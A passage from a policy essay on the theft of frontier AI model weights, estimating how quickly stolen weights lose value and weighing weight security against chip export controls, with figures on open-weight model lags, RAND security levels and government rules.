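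METR measured overall progress, so the algorithmic speedup at Anthropic has to be calculated. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that about half of ordinary progress comes from algorithms and half from more compute, so algorithmic progress would have to be 2.6 times as fast to produce that speedup. With Tadepalli's lower share for AI, it would be less than twice as fast. Either way, AI is speeding up research about as much as the scenario expected, and a thief could have a research assistant roughly as useful as the one China steals in the scenario.

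The scenario's China could use a stolen model much more easily than the real China could, though. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute only because the government has pooled almost all of the country's AI chips. In the real China of 2026, Moonshot and DeepSeek each ran short of chips while other companies held some too. If five companies had split the scenario's Chinese compute equally, each would have had a tenth of OpenBrain's. With a stolen Agent-2, any one of them could then have worked at about a tenth of OpenBrain's pace, instead of half.

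## How quickly do stolen weights lose value?

A stolen model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft, while everyone else's models keep improving. How much value it loses depends on the thief's alternatives and aims. A state that could have trained an equal model itself will consider how much training one would cost now, and a criminal group will consider how soon it could download one for free. A government competing with a rival cares most about how far the copy has fallen behind the rival's best model.

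### What would an equal model cost to train later?

Training the example model took 42 million H100-hours. A developer who starts later has better methods and needs fewer. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, as it did from 2012 to 2023, the share still needed after t months is:

share = ½^(t ÷ 8)

After a year this comes to 35%, or about 15 million chip-hours.

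The dollar cost of training an equivalent model falls faster than the computation needed, because chips improve too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two trends. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years, or grew 1.4 times a year. Together with the 2.8-fold yearly gain from better methods, this cuts the cost about fourfold a year, so after a year the stolen copy is worth about 25% of its original training cost. In one of the paper's examples, the cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year.

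At that rate, training the example model, which originally cost $60–125 million, would cost $15–31 million a year later. A state able to train its own models would have little reason to pay much more than that for a year-old copy, except to avoid the experiments it would otherwise have to run. For a thief under chip controls, 35% is probably the better figure, since it may be unable to buy the newer chips.

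Most recent estimates of how fast methods improve are higher, and they vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about six times, or nine counting only models that used the best methods of their day. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites published estimates from three to 60 times a year.

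| Yearly fall in compute needed | Share needed after six months | After one year | After two years | Time on 100 H100s, starting a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 59% | 35% | 13% | 17 years |
| 6 times | 41% | 17% | 3% | 8 years |
| 9 times | 33% | 11% | 1% | 5 years |
| 60 times | 13% | 2% | 0.03% | 10 months |

A thief with a hundred chips still could not train an equally capable model, except on the most extreme estimate. A state with 100,000 H100s could have trained the model in 17 days at the start and in three to six days a year later.

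The estimates vary so much because nobody can observe the quality of a training method directly. *A Rosetta Stone* estimates how much extra compute improves ability within a family of similar models, then attributes the remaining improvement to better methods. Its results for three different families range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year.

Individual pairs of models can fall outside even that range. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Grok 4 scored 147.4 after the largest known training run. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with what Epoch AI estimates was about 86 times less compute. But xAI, which made Grok 4, may have used its compute unusually inefficiently, and Anthropic accuses Moonshot, which made Kimi K2.5, of training on Claude's outputs.

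A stolen model may hold its value longer for a thief with little computing power than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help mainly at large scale: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. A thief with a small cluster would therefore save less compute by using them. The best methods are also increasingly secret. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. A thief who doesn't know the new methods can't use them to train a replacement with less compute.

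### How long until an equal model is free?

The second measure is the time until someone publishes an equal model or the thief's own country develops one. Part of that time goes into getting the copy to run:

useful life = time until an equal model appears − set-up time

If an equally capable model appears six to nine months after the stolen model's release, and set-up takes two months, the thief has four to seven months to use the stolen model before its equal appears. This assumes the theft happens on the day of release. An earlier theft would give the thief more time, and a theft three months after release would leave only one to four months.

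David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, Axios reported in June 2026 in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The most recent measurement of the lag for open-weight models is much shorter. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched its score and the release of its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. A thief who stole Fable 5.1 on its first day and needed 60 days to set it up would have been ahead of the free alternative for only four days.

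That was the shortest gap Raschka listed. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December, but a thief can download a Chinese model instead.

Other measurements put open-weight models further back:

- On general ability, Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.
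- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in its April tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), that model was about six months behind.
- In cybersecurity, AISI measured four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports on the newer GLM-5.3.

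After two months of set-up, these figures leave a thief between two and six months.

Chinese models, including those with private weights, trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and it may be widening again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that chip controls, immature Chinese hardware and the American crackdown on distillation could stretch it to as much as nine months.

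### Why the estimates differ

Scores rise in jumps as new models come out, so a follower's score rarely equals a leader's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 describes three ways to measure the follower's lag. You can count back to the leading model that scored just above the follower, to the one just below it, or, as the blogger prefers, to a smooth line through all the leaders' scores.

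The choice of comparison model can change the estimated lag by months. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, which puts it between Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from five months earlier, and GPT-5 (150.0), from more than eight months earlier. K2.6's margin of error, from 148 to 159, also includes the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. CAISI ran the same tests on GLM-5.2 and two leading American models, with the American companies' outer safeguards switched off.

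| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

China appears to have caught up in the first two rows because of what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader has had almost no room to pull ahead on that task since then. To avoid this problem, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of tests, because each test suits the era that produced it.

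The gap between models also looks smaller when measured by scores than by dates, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. It can also hide a large difference on hard tasks. The 2.7% difference that Stanford's AI Index found between the best American and Chinese models, as reported by Caixin Global (2026), therefore doesn't establish that they are equally capable.

Developers tend to rate their own models generously. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had created and kept private so that no developer could train on the answers.

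These measurements cover only released models. Raschka notes that American companies may have reached a given score months before the public could see it, which would make the true gap longer. Chinese companies or the Chinese government may also have better models than they have shown. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to rule this out. A Chinese agency with access to such a model would gain less from a theft than the public figures imply.

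The best guide to how quickly stolen weights lose value to a thief is the gap between models on the thief's intended task. Kimi K3's 95-day gap is for general ability, but in British and American tests in July it was far behind the leading models at hacking.

### How far does the copy fall behind the frontier?

The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a stolen copy of the leading model would be 14 points behind the leader after a year. If open-weight models stayed eight points behind the leader, their average gap since January, the copy would also be six points behind the best open-weight model.

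Hacking ability has grown faster still. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. At the newer rate, the length grows about sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, although AISI doesn't know whether this will last.

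A thief would have had the best model only briefly in late 2026, according to Raschka's dates. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and the next clear advance, Fable 5.1, followed 84 days later, on 1 September. A thief who took Fable 5 on its first day and needed 60 days to set it up could have used it for 24 days before a better model went on sale. By early December, Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, and an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had overtaken Fable 5.

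The age of stolen weights matters if the thief has an opponent with a newer model. Pilz and colleagues use the example of trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit. A state trying to get into a rival's networks is in a similar position if the rival uses its newest model to defend them. The thief can make up for some of an older model's weakness by having it generate longer answers, but only with enough chips to do so. An agency reading captured documents has no such opponent, so its copy is just as useful six months later.

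### Why access spreads while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues explain how a capability can become widely available without its inventors losing their lead. Improvements in chips or methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of capability, which they call the access effect. The same improvements also let everyone reach a higher level with the money they already spend, which they call the performance effect.

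The developer with the largest budget is the first that can afford to train a new capability into a model. Later a medium-sized company can afford it, and eventually an individual can, but by then the large developer has moved on to something better. In practice the leaders also increase their budgets faster than others do and keep some of their methods secret, so their advantage can grow.

For a follower who trains its own models, the wait depends on the difference in compute:

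wait in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

A state with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait 2.2 years if the compute needed halves every eight months, and 1.3 years if it falls sixfold a year. The compute needed would have to fall 48-fold before the thief with a hundred H100s could train the example model in a year. That fall would take 3.7 years at the slower rate and 2.2 years at the faster one.

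Theft is one way to avoid the wait that Pilz and colleagues model, and they also name paid access and published weights. But published weights have already cut the wait to a few months for everyone. Stolen copies therefore lose their value quickly mainly because companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai publish their best models. If these companies stopped, a thief with few chips might keep an advantage for years.

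The model also has an exception for jobs with a practical ceiling on performance, such as recognising a fixed set of spoken commands. Better AI models add little in these jobs, and smaller developers catch up, so a stolen frontier model has hardly any value for them, even on the day it is stolen.

### What lasts longer than the lead?

The risk that a stolen copy will cause the serious harm that worries Nevo falls only as people protect themselves, even when newer models come out. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. A theft takes that time away because the thief gets the capability while defenders are still making repairs.

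How long stolen weights stay dangerous varies by field. Companies can fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, though many of their customers will install the fix late or never. Biology may be much harder to defend. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In that case, restricting laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders would make more sense than relying on defenders to have a better model.

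Defenders may also need permission to use their advantage. An AI system that protects a network needs access to it, and one that looks for attempts to manipulate people might have to read their private messages. Laws or customers may not allow this, however good the model is.

If an equally capable model becomes free to download after five months, however, the theft makes little difference from then on. The stolen copy can still do as much harm as before, but so can the free model, so recovering or destroying the copy would achieve very little.

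Stolen weights keep their value longer when the developer withholds the model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it to the public. On the test of turning flaws into attacks, it scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5. In late July, Kimi K3 scored 32%, the best result for an open-weight model at the time, according to UK AISI and CAISI. More than three months after the announcement, no legally available model matched a stolen copy of Mythos Preview for this kind of work.

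Even when the developer sells an equally capable model, its safeguards usually block some requests. A subscription is therefore a poor substitute for stolen weights if the thief wants to make those requests. Open-weight models are closer substitutes. GLM-5.2, for example, didn't refuse any of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building attacks.

The thief also keeps whatever the model has produced. An agency that spends four months searching foreign software might find a hundred flaws that nobody else knows about, and it can keep using them after the model is out of date. The same goes for the names behind anonymous accounts, or the contents of a million intercepted letters.

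Some of these results stay valuable longer than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long a training method stays valuable, which depends on how soon a better one replaces it and how soon someone else discovers it. Undisclosed software flaws have a shelf life too, and better models probably shorten it. A flaw like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD might now survive only until the next model searches the same code.

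Research progress is more durable. In the earlier example of a state with a tenth of the leader's chips, a stolen model made research 7–18% faster. Over six months, that adds between two weeks and a month of progress. The gain is small, but the state can build on it in every later model.

### A thief who can come back

The discussion so far assumes that the thief takes a single copy. An intruder who stays inside a developer's systems can take each new model as it appears and so always have the latest one. At a pace of one major release every 84 days, an intruder who stayed for 14 months, as the SolarWinds intruders did, could take about five generations of a model.

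If the thief copies every model on its release day and again needs 60 days for set-up, it would run the newest public model for the last 24 days of each 84-day cycle and the previous one for the rest. Set-up should get faster with practice, because successive models from one developer often share much of their design and software. If set-up took two weeks, the thief would have the newest model for 70 of the 84 days. With access to unreleased models, the thief could even run them before the developer's customers can.

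This would change the third measure most. A single theft leaves a state one generation behind after three months and about four behind after a year, while lasting access keeps it within one generation. Falling behind would matter much less to a criminal group that needs a model for one operation.

Access is difficult to keep, because each theft requires moving several terabytes out of the developer's network, and one discovery can end the operation. A spy who can no longer copy weights may still be able to pass on training methods, as happens in the scenario *AI 2027*.

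A thief who steals newer weights still has the same chips, however. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a successor to the example model would need about 9 terabytes of memory after one year, slightly more than the thief's hundred H100s have.

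## Should governments put weight security or chip controls first?

A government worried about stolen weights can make them harder to steal or make chips harder for the thief to get. A rough model helps compare the two policies.

Let p be the chance that a large state steals a frontier model's weights, and let c be the chips it has as a share of the chips it wants. If we count the full value of each kind of use as 1, the state's expected gains from theft are about:

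large-scale gain = p × c

small-scale gain = p

Large-scale uses, such as running the model across an economy, grow with the number of chips, but small-scale uses, such as searching foreign software for flaws, need so few chips that c can be ignored. The table starts from the invented figures p = 0.6 and c = 0.1.

| Policy | p | c | Large-scale gain | Small-scale gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
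| Halve the chance of theft | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Halve the chips | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Halve both | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.3 |

Halving either number halves the large-scale gain, but only a lower chance of theft reduces the small-scale gain. Chip controls would have to remove almost every chip in a large state to affect small-scale uses, because a hundred H100s are about one part in 18,000 of the computing power inside China. The controls also aim mainly at China, so they do little about a criminal group or most small states, whose gain depends almost entirely on p.

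The thief needs only one frontier model, so p depends on the whole industry. Suppose three developers each have a 26% chance of losing their weights, and the three risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them loses its weights is:

1 − 0.74³ ≈ 0.6

If one of the three companies made theft impossible, p would fall only to 0.45. To halve p, all three would have to cut their own risk from 26% to about 11%. A careful company can protect its own models, but it can't do much about the risk to everyone else.

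### Does a chip shortage make theft more likely?

The model treats p and c as independent, but they probably aren't. Chip controls limit how many copies of an AI model a state can run, and they also make it harder for the state to train good models of its own. Stealing weights would give the state a good model without having to train one, but chip controls would still limit how many copies it could run.

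Let q be the quality of the state's own best model, with the frontier model at 1. At large scale, the state can achieve q × c with its own model and c with a stolen one. Suppose tighter controls cut c from 0.1 to 0.05, and q drops from 0.8 to 0.6 because the state has fewer chips for training.

| | Before tighter controls | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale output with its own model | 0.08 | 0.03 |
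| Large-scale output with a stolen model | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| What a successful theft adds at large scale | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| What a successful theft adds at small scale | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The controls cut the state's large-scale output by more than 60% without a theft, and still by half with one. But with the controls in place, a successful theft adds twice as much at small scale, because the stolen model is so much better than anything the state can train. If that tempted the state to try harder and raised p from 0.6 to 0.8, the small-scale gain in the first model would rise to 0.8 as well. The large-scale gain would still fall, from 0.06 to 0.04.

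There is some indirect evidence that a shortage of computing power pushes developers towards illicit methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the AI competition between the United States and China, describes how Chinese developers have kept close behind by getting restricted chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and by distilling American models. Stealing weights would be another obvious workaround. But an intelligence service would probably want a model like Mythos Preview however many chips its country had, so the shortage may add little to an already strong motive.

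### Can developers keep weights safe from a state?

Some people in the industry think trying to lower p is a waste of effort. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, takes their case seriously but disagrees with it in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He says they believe either that nobody can protect AI systems from skilled government hackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

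An attacker needs only one of many possible ways in. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium plant at Natanz, although Iran had tried hard to protect it. That attack, known as Stuxnet, reportedly cost about a billion dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training the example model.

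Brundage recommends protecting fewer things and protecting them better. He expects most algorithmic secrets to leak, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later came to a similar view of these secrets, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and so cannot be secured in one place. Model weights can be secured this way. They are enormous, and hardly anyone needs to read them directly. Even the developer's own researchers can do nearly all their work by sending the model questions.

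The size of model weights helps protect them because the text a model sends out takes up very little data. A cluster that writes 20,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, sends out only 80 kilobytes a second. If its outside connection were limited to that rate, 4 terabytes of weights would take over a year and a half to leave, even if the theft used the whole connection. This protection weakens as a service grows. A site with a thousand times as many users needs a connection a thousand times as fast, which could carry the same file in 14 hours.

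Brundage therefore wants more than a limit on data transfer speed. In his sketch, equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only certain kinds of questions and answers, and anything else triggers a careful review. Several people must approve any transfer of weights, guards watch anyone who goes near the chips, and well-funded teams of friendly hackers keep testing the whole system.

He gives two examples of security that has worked. No terrorist has used a stolen nuclear weapon on an American city, though many would like to. And the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites have mostly kept their secret keys safe, even though billions of people rely on those keys every day. Neither case closely resembles protecting a frontier model. Nuclear weapons stay in storage almost all the time, and a secret key fits in one small device, while a popular model runs on thousands of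 chips in many buildings at once. The examples do show that determined organisations can protect something valuable for decades, but they give little indication of what it would cost an AI company to do so.

Weight security would also be pointless if a rival could get the same model by distillation, but Brundage argues that people overstate what distillation achieves. Even if DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's o1, and he had seen no proof that it did, R1 did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. Epoch AI later doubted that distillation can close a tenfold gap in compute, which supports his argument.

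By his test, security is good enough if stealing a model costs far more than recreating it. Recreating the example model would take a $60–125 million training run, plus the experiments beforehand. But a thief could do it for that price only if it could get the chips. A state under chip controls may be unable to train such a model at any price, so it would pay much more to steal one. Weight security therefore has to be stronger when chip controls work well.

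### Where do developers stand on RAND's five levels?

RAND describes five levels of weight security, each named here for the most dangerous attacker it should usually stop. The last column gives examples.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A student trying out hacking tools |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Someone scanning thousands of companies for an easy one |
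| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A ransomware gang, or an employee who copies files |
| 4 | The best state hackers on a standard operation | A major power's intelligence service with many targets |
| 5 | The best state hackers on a top-priority operation | The same service when this theft matters more than almost anything else |

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the first, third and fifth levels in similarly plain terms. The standard of proof is lower for level 5, the highest. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, RAND expects a level 4 system to "likely thwart" most of the attacks in question, but for level 5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would do so.

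The same essay puts frontier developers at about level 3, which roughly agrees with the December report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic there or lower. Some of the lapses it lists were quite basic. In March 2026 a wrongly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. Later that month the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. None of these incidents exposed weights, which companies probably guard more closely than web pages, but the incidents don't suggest that either company could keep out a major intelligence service.

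Anthropic has made some progress towards RAND's level 4. It lets its computers run only approved programs, a measure that RAND lists for that level. It also limits how fast data can leave its network, but it applies the limit in the network, and RAND would want it built into the hardware.

Anthropic itself recommends more than this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI dramatically accelerates AI research. In November Anthropic told investors it might be about to reach that threshold. If so, the industry is close to needing level 4 by Anthropic's standard, but its leading companies have reached level 3 at best.

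Anthropic has not promised to reach level 4 unilaterally. Under its earlier policy, it had committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind less careful rivals. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, but the arithmetic for three developers partly supports it. If only one company slowed down to reach level 4, it would bear the whole burden and lower p by only a quarter.

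Level 5 is further off. Anthropic (2026), explaining the new policy, quotes RAND's judgement that this level is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. The company instead aims to try unusual ideas for much stronger security, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that work on two such projects had begun by April. A first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, also came out in 2026. It is meant to suit AI data centres in particular, keep researchers productive and allow for updates as attacks change.

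*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND researcher who led the original study, calls for a national effort to reach that level. He expects a growing threat from the best-resourced attackers and also from those with fewer resources, whom AI models will increasingly help. If a company kept the same level 3 defenses while these weaker attackers improved, its effective security level would fall.

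### The case for putting chips first

Anthropic's paper on 2028 argues that compute decides who can compete. Talent, data and better algorithms matter too, but developers can't get far without enough chips. Better algorithms most benefit the developers with the most chips, and developers need chips to run the experiments that find them. Anthropic expects a lead in compute to grow into a lasting lead in AI as models do more of the research.

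It argues that tighter controls, together with action against distillation, could put the United States 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It also cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At that ratio, c would be about 0.09 if China wanted as much compute as America had.

The scenario in *AI 2027* fits the view that chip controls should come first, since China steals a leading model but still progresses at half the American pace for lack of chips. Chips also stay useful longer than stolen weights. A free model may match a stolen one within about six months, whereas a chip works for years and can run the better models released in that time. If a government let a rival buy 100,000 advanced chips, the rival would still be using them long after a model stolen on the same day had become ordinary.

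But the paper's recommendations cover chips, distillation and the export of American AI, not the theft of weights. That omission is strange given one of the paper's own examples. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese company had been the first to build a model like Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks on its own. A Chinese agency with a stolen copy would have had the same system soon after Anthropic did. It could have run the model on a few hundred chips, so the 11-to-1 disadvantage would have made almost no difference.

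Comparisons of Chinese and American chip production also matter less for a state that steals a model than for one that develops its own. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A falling ratio would make it harder for China to win a race to train bigger models. But the ratio would halve if Nvidia doubled its output and Huawei's stayed the same, and the number of agents a state can run on a stolen model depends on how many chips it has, regardless of how many Nvidia sells to others.

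Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, since it competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips. An issue of the ChinAI newsletter, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, goes further and accuses the company of "an unfounded confidence in asserted opinions not based in fact". That seems too harsh about chips, since Moonshot and DeepSeek both blamed a lack of computing power when they limited their services. The forecast of a one-to-two-year lead is much less certain.

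### Will chips remain a bottleneck?

In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the British research institute Chatham House disputes the idea that whoever controls chips controls AI. It accepts that this logic held for early semiconductors in the Cold War, when computing power depended almost entirely on hardware, but gives three reasons for thinking it no longer does.

Chip smuggling is widespread and profitable, and intermediaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore have allegedly helped. Developers can also improve models by designing them better and running them more efficiently, as DeepSeek did when it released a strong model at a far lower price than its American competitors. And countries increasingly compete over how widely they use AI, and small models on ordinary chips may be good enough for that.

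The second reason is now a weaker argument against chip controls. DeepSeek's efficiency was real, but by November 2026 it was limiting its free users because it had too few chips. A method that halves the computing power needed for each answer lets a developer serve twice as many people, but an American company with ten times as many chips can use it too. Efficiency helps a country reach a fixed level of ability, but it doesn't help much in catching up with a rival that is also improving.

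A thief, though, often needs only a fixed level of ability. In the model, better software raises c without any new chips, because the state needs fewer chips for the same work. If chip controls left a state with a tenth of the chips it wanted, and better software then doubled the output of each chip, the state would have the equivalent of a fifth. Controls would have to keep tightening to hold c constant, while a measure that stops a theft works however efficient the software gets.

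Chatham House proposes keeping controls and adding layers to them, so that an adversary would have to get round several at once. Governments could limit the computing power available for training powerful models, restrict what questions people may put to a model and how many, and check who is using frontier systems through the cloud. These are sensible measures against someone who rents a model. But a state that has the weights and its own chips can ignore the question limits and the cloud checks, because no company stands between it and the model. Those two layers therefore work only if the weights are secure.

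### What does each policy cost?

The main drawback of weight security is slower research. If fewer people may use the weights directly, some of those without access will find it harder to contribute. If a developer keeps its teams from knowing about each other's work, fewer colleagues can spot a mistake. Brundage thinks that no company could accept measures that slowed it by half, or that annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. The strictest traditional methods don't suit the industry either, because requiring everyone to have a security clearance would exclude the many foreign citizens American AI companies depend on.

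A rough calculation suggests how much delay might be acceptable. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and a theft would wipe out its lead. Lowering p from 0.6 to 0.3 then saves:

0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months of expected lead

A developer whose research slowed by 15% for a year would lose the same 1.8 months. This comparison probably overstates the value of security in a race, because a thief with few chips would soon fall behind again. But it ignores the small-scale harm a theft could do, which may be a better reason for security than the race.

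The developer bears all of the delay, while other people could suffer most of the harm if a criminal group or a hostile state got hold of the model. Brundage adds that the theft might not even damage the company's reputation, because the public may never learn about it. We should therefore expect developers to spend less on security than would be best for society as a whole.

Protecting only a few models would cost less. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stronger security for models that developers use internally and that pose more risk than anything they have released. These include unreleased models, versions without safeguards that researchers use for testing, and versions trained to be better at hacking. Stricter rules would disturb few people outside the company because most customers never use these models, although OpenAI gives vetted security specialists access to some of its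 hacking versions. The essay also suggests asking staff which restrictions they could live with, since people will try to get round rules they hate.

Chip controls cost chipmakers sales. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, values 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, keeping a million of them out of China would mean up to $25 billion in lost sales. The loss is smaller when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else. In early 2026, when H100s without a fixed contract had sold out, the loss might have been close to zero. It would be larger now in South-East Asia, where data centres that used to serve Chinese companies are looking for new customers.

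Chip controls also hurt friendly countries. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most from the broad controls that the United States announced in January 2025. Malaysia's data centres had a capacity of only 100 megawatts in 2023, and builders planned to raise this to about 3,500 by 2027, much of it for the newest Nvidia chips. The American company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there. CSIS worried more that countries treated this way would gradually build AI systems independent of the United States.

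People disagree most about whether controls speed up China's own chip industry. Anthropic sees little evidence that they do. Beijing was already spending heavily on semiconductors under plans that began years before the controls, and its manufacturers still can't get the most advanced chipmaking machines or produce enough fast memory. Yet Chinese companies now have more than half of their home market, partly because of the controls. The extra sales and experience could matter a great deal in the 2030s, even if they add few chips before 2028. This effect is easy to overlook because it comes late, and the country that imposed the controls can't reverse it.

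### What have governments done?

The United States tried to combine both policies in January 2025, when the Biden administration, a week before leaving office, issued a rule restricting chips and weights. Eighteen close allies could buy as many advanced chips as they wanted, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy none. Most countries fell in between, each limited to the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027. Companies that met strict conditions could get more, and small buyers could order up to 1,699 without a licence.

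These limits restricted training far more than running a stolen model. With 49,901 H100s, a country would need about five weeks to train the example model and nearly ten months for a run the size of Grok 4's. It could use the same chips to run half a million agents on a stolen copy. A buyer with 1,699 H100s would need almost three years to train the example model, but could immediately run about 17,000 agents on a stolen copy.

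The rule also required a licence to send certain weights abroad. The threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, so the rule would have covered Grok 4 but not the example model. Published weights were exempt. CSIS pointed out that this gave countries with limited access to American AI a reason to favour open-weight models, of which China was already the leading supplier.

The licence requirement would not have stopped a spy, but another part of the rule might have made theft harder. Companies that wanted to install large numbers of chips in the middle group of countries had to meet 19 requirements, some about protecting weights. They had to limit how fast anyone could read data and let people reach the weights only through narrow interfaces, much as Brundage recommends. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also lists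 checks on staff, suppliers and owners, and the US government's highest security standard for ordinary cloud services. Companies wanted the chips enough that they would probably have paid for the security.

The requirements in the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but by then the Trump administration had decided to drop the rule, so no one ever had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, as part of the rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

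The United States has put chip controls first, though not very consistently. According to Chatham House, the administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 and put a 25% tariff on it, while Congress worked on a bill that would make companies verify where their chips are. Chatham House complains that allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies are part of the supply chain, can't plan around a policy that keeps changing.

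Weight security has remained mostly voluntary. A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. But the order sets no security standard for developers and rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. Its only security conditions for frontier models cover how the government handles models that developers choose to share with it.

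In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump in which they further promised to monitor their models, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and to let an independent committee of the board oversee the work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists hacking, biological and chemical risks among those the companies must watch for, but does not list the theft of weights. The president called the accord morally binding. An auditor could still decide to examine weight security, and would have reason to, because a criminal who copied a model could run it without the company's controls.

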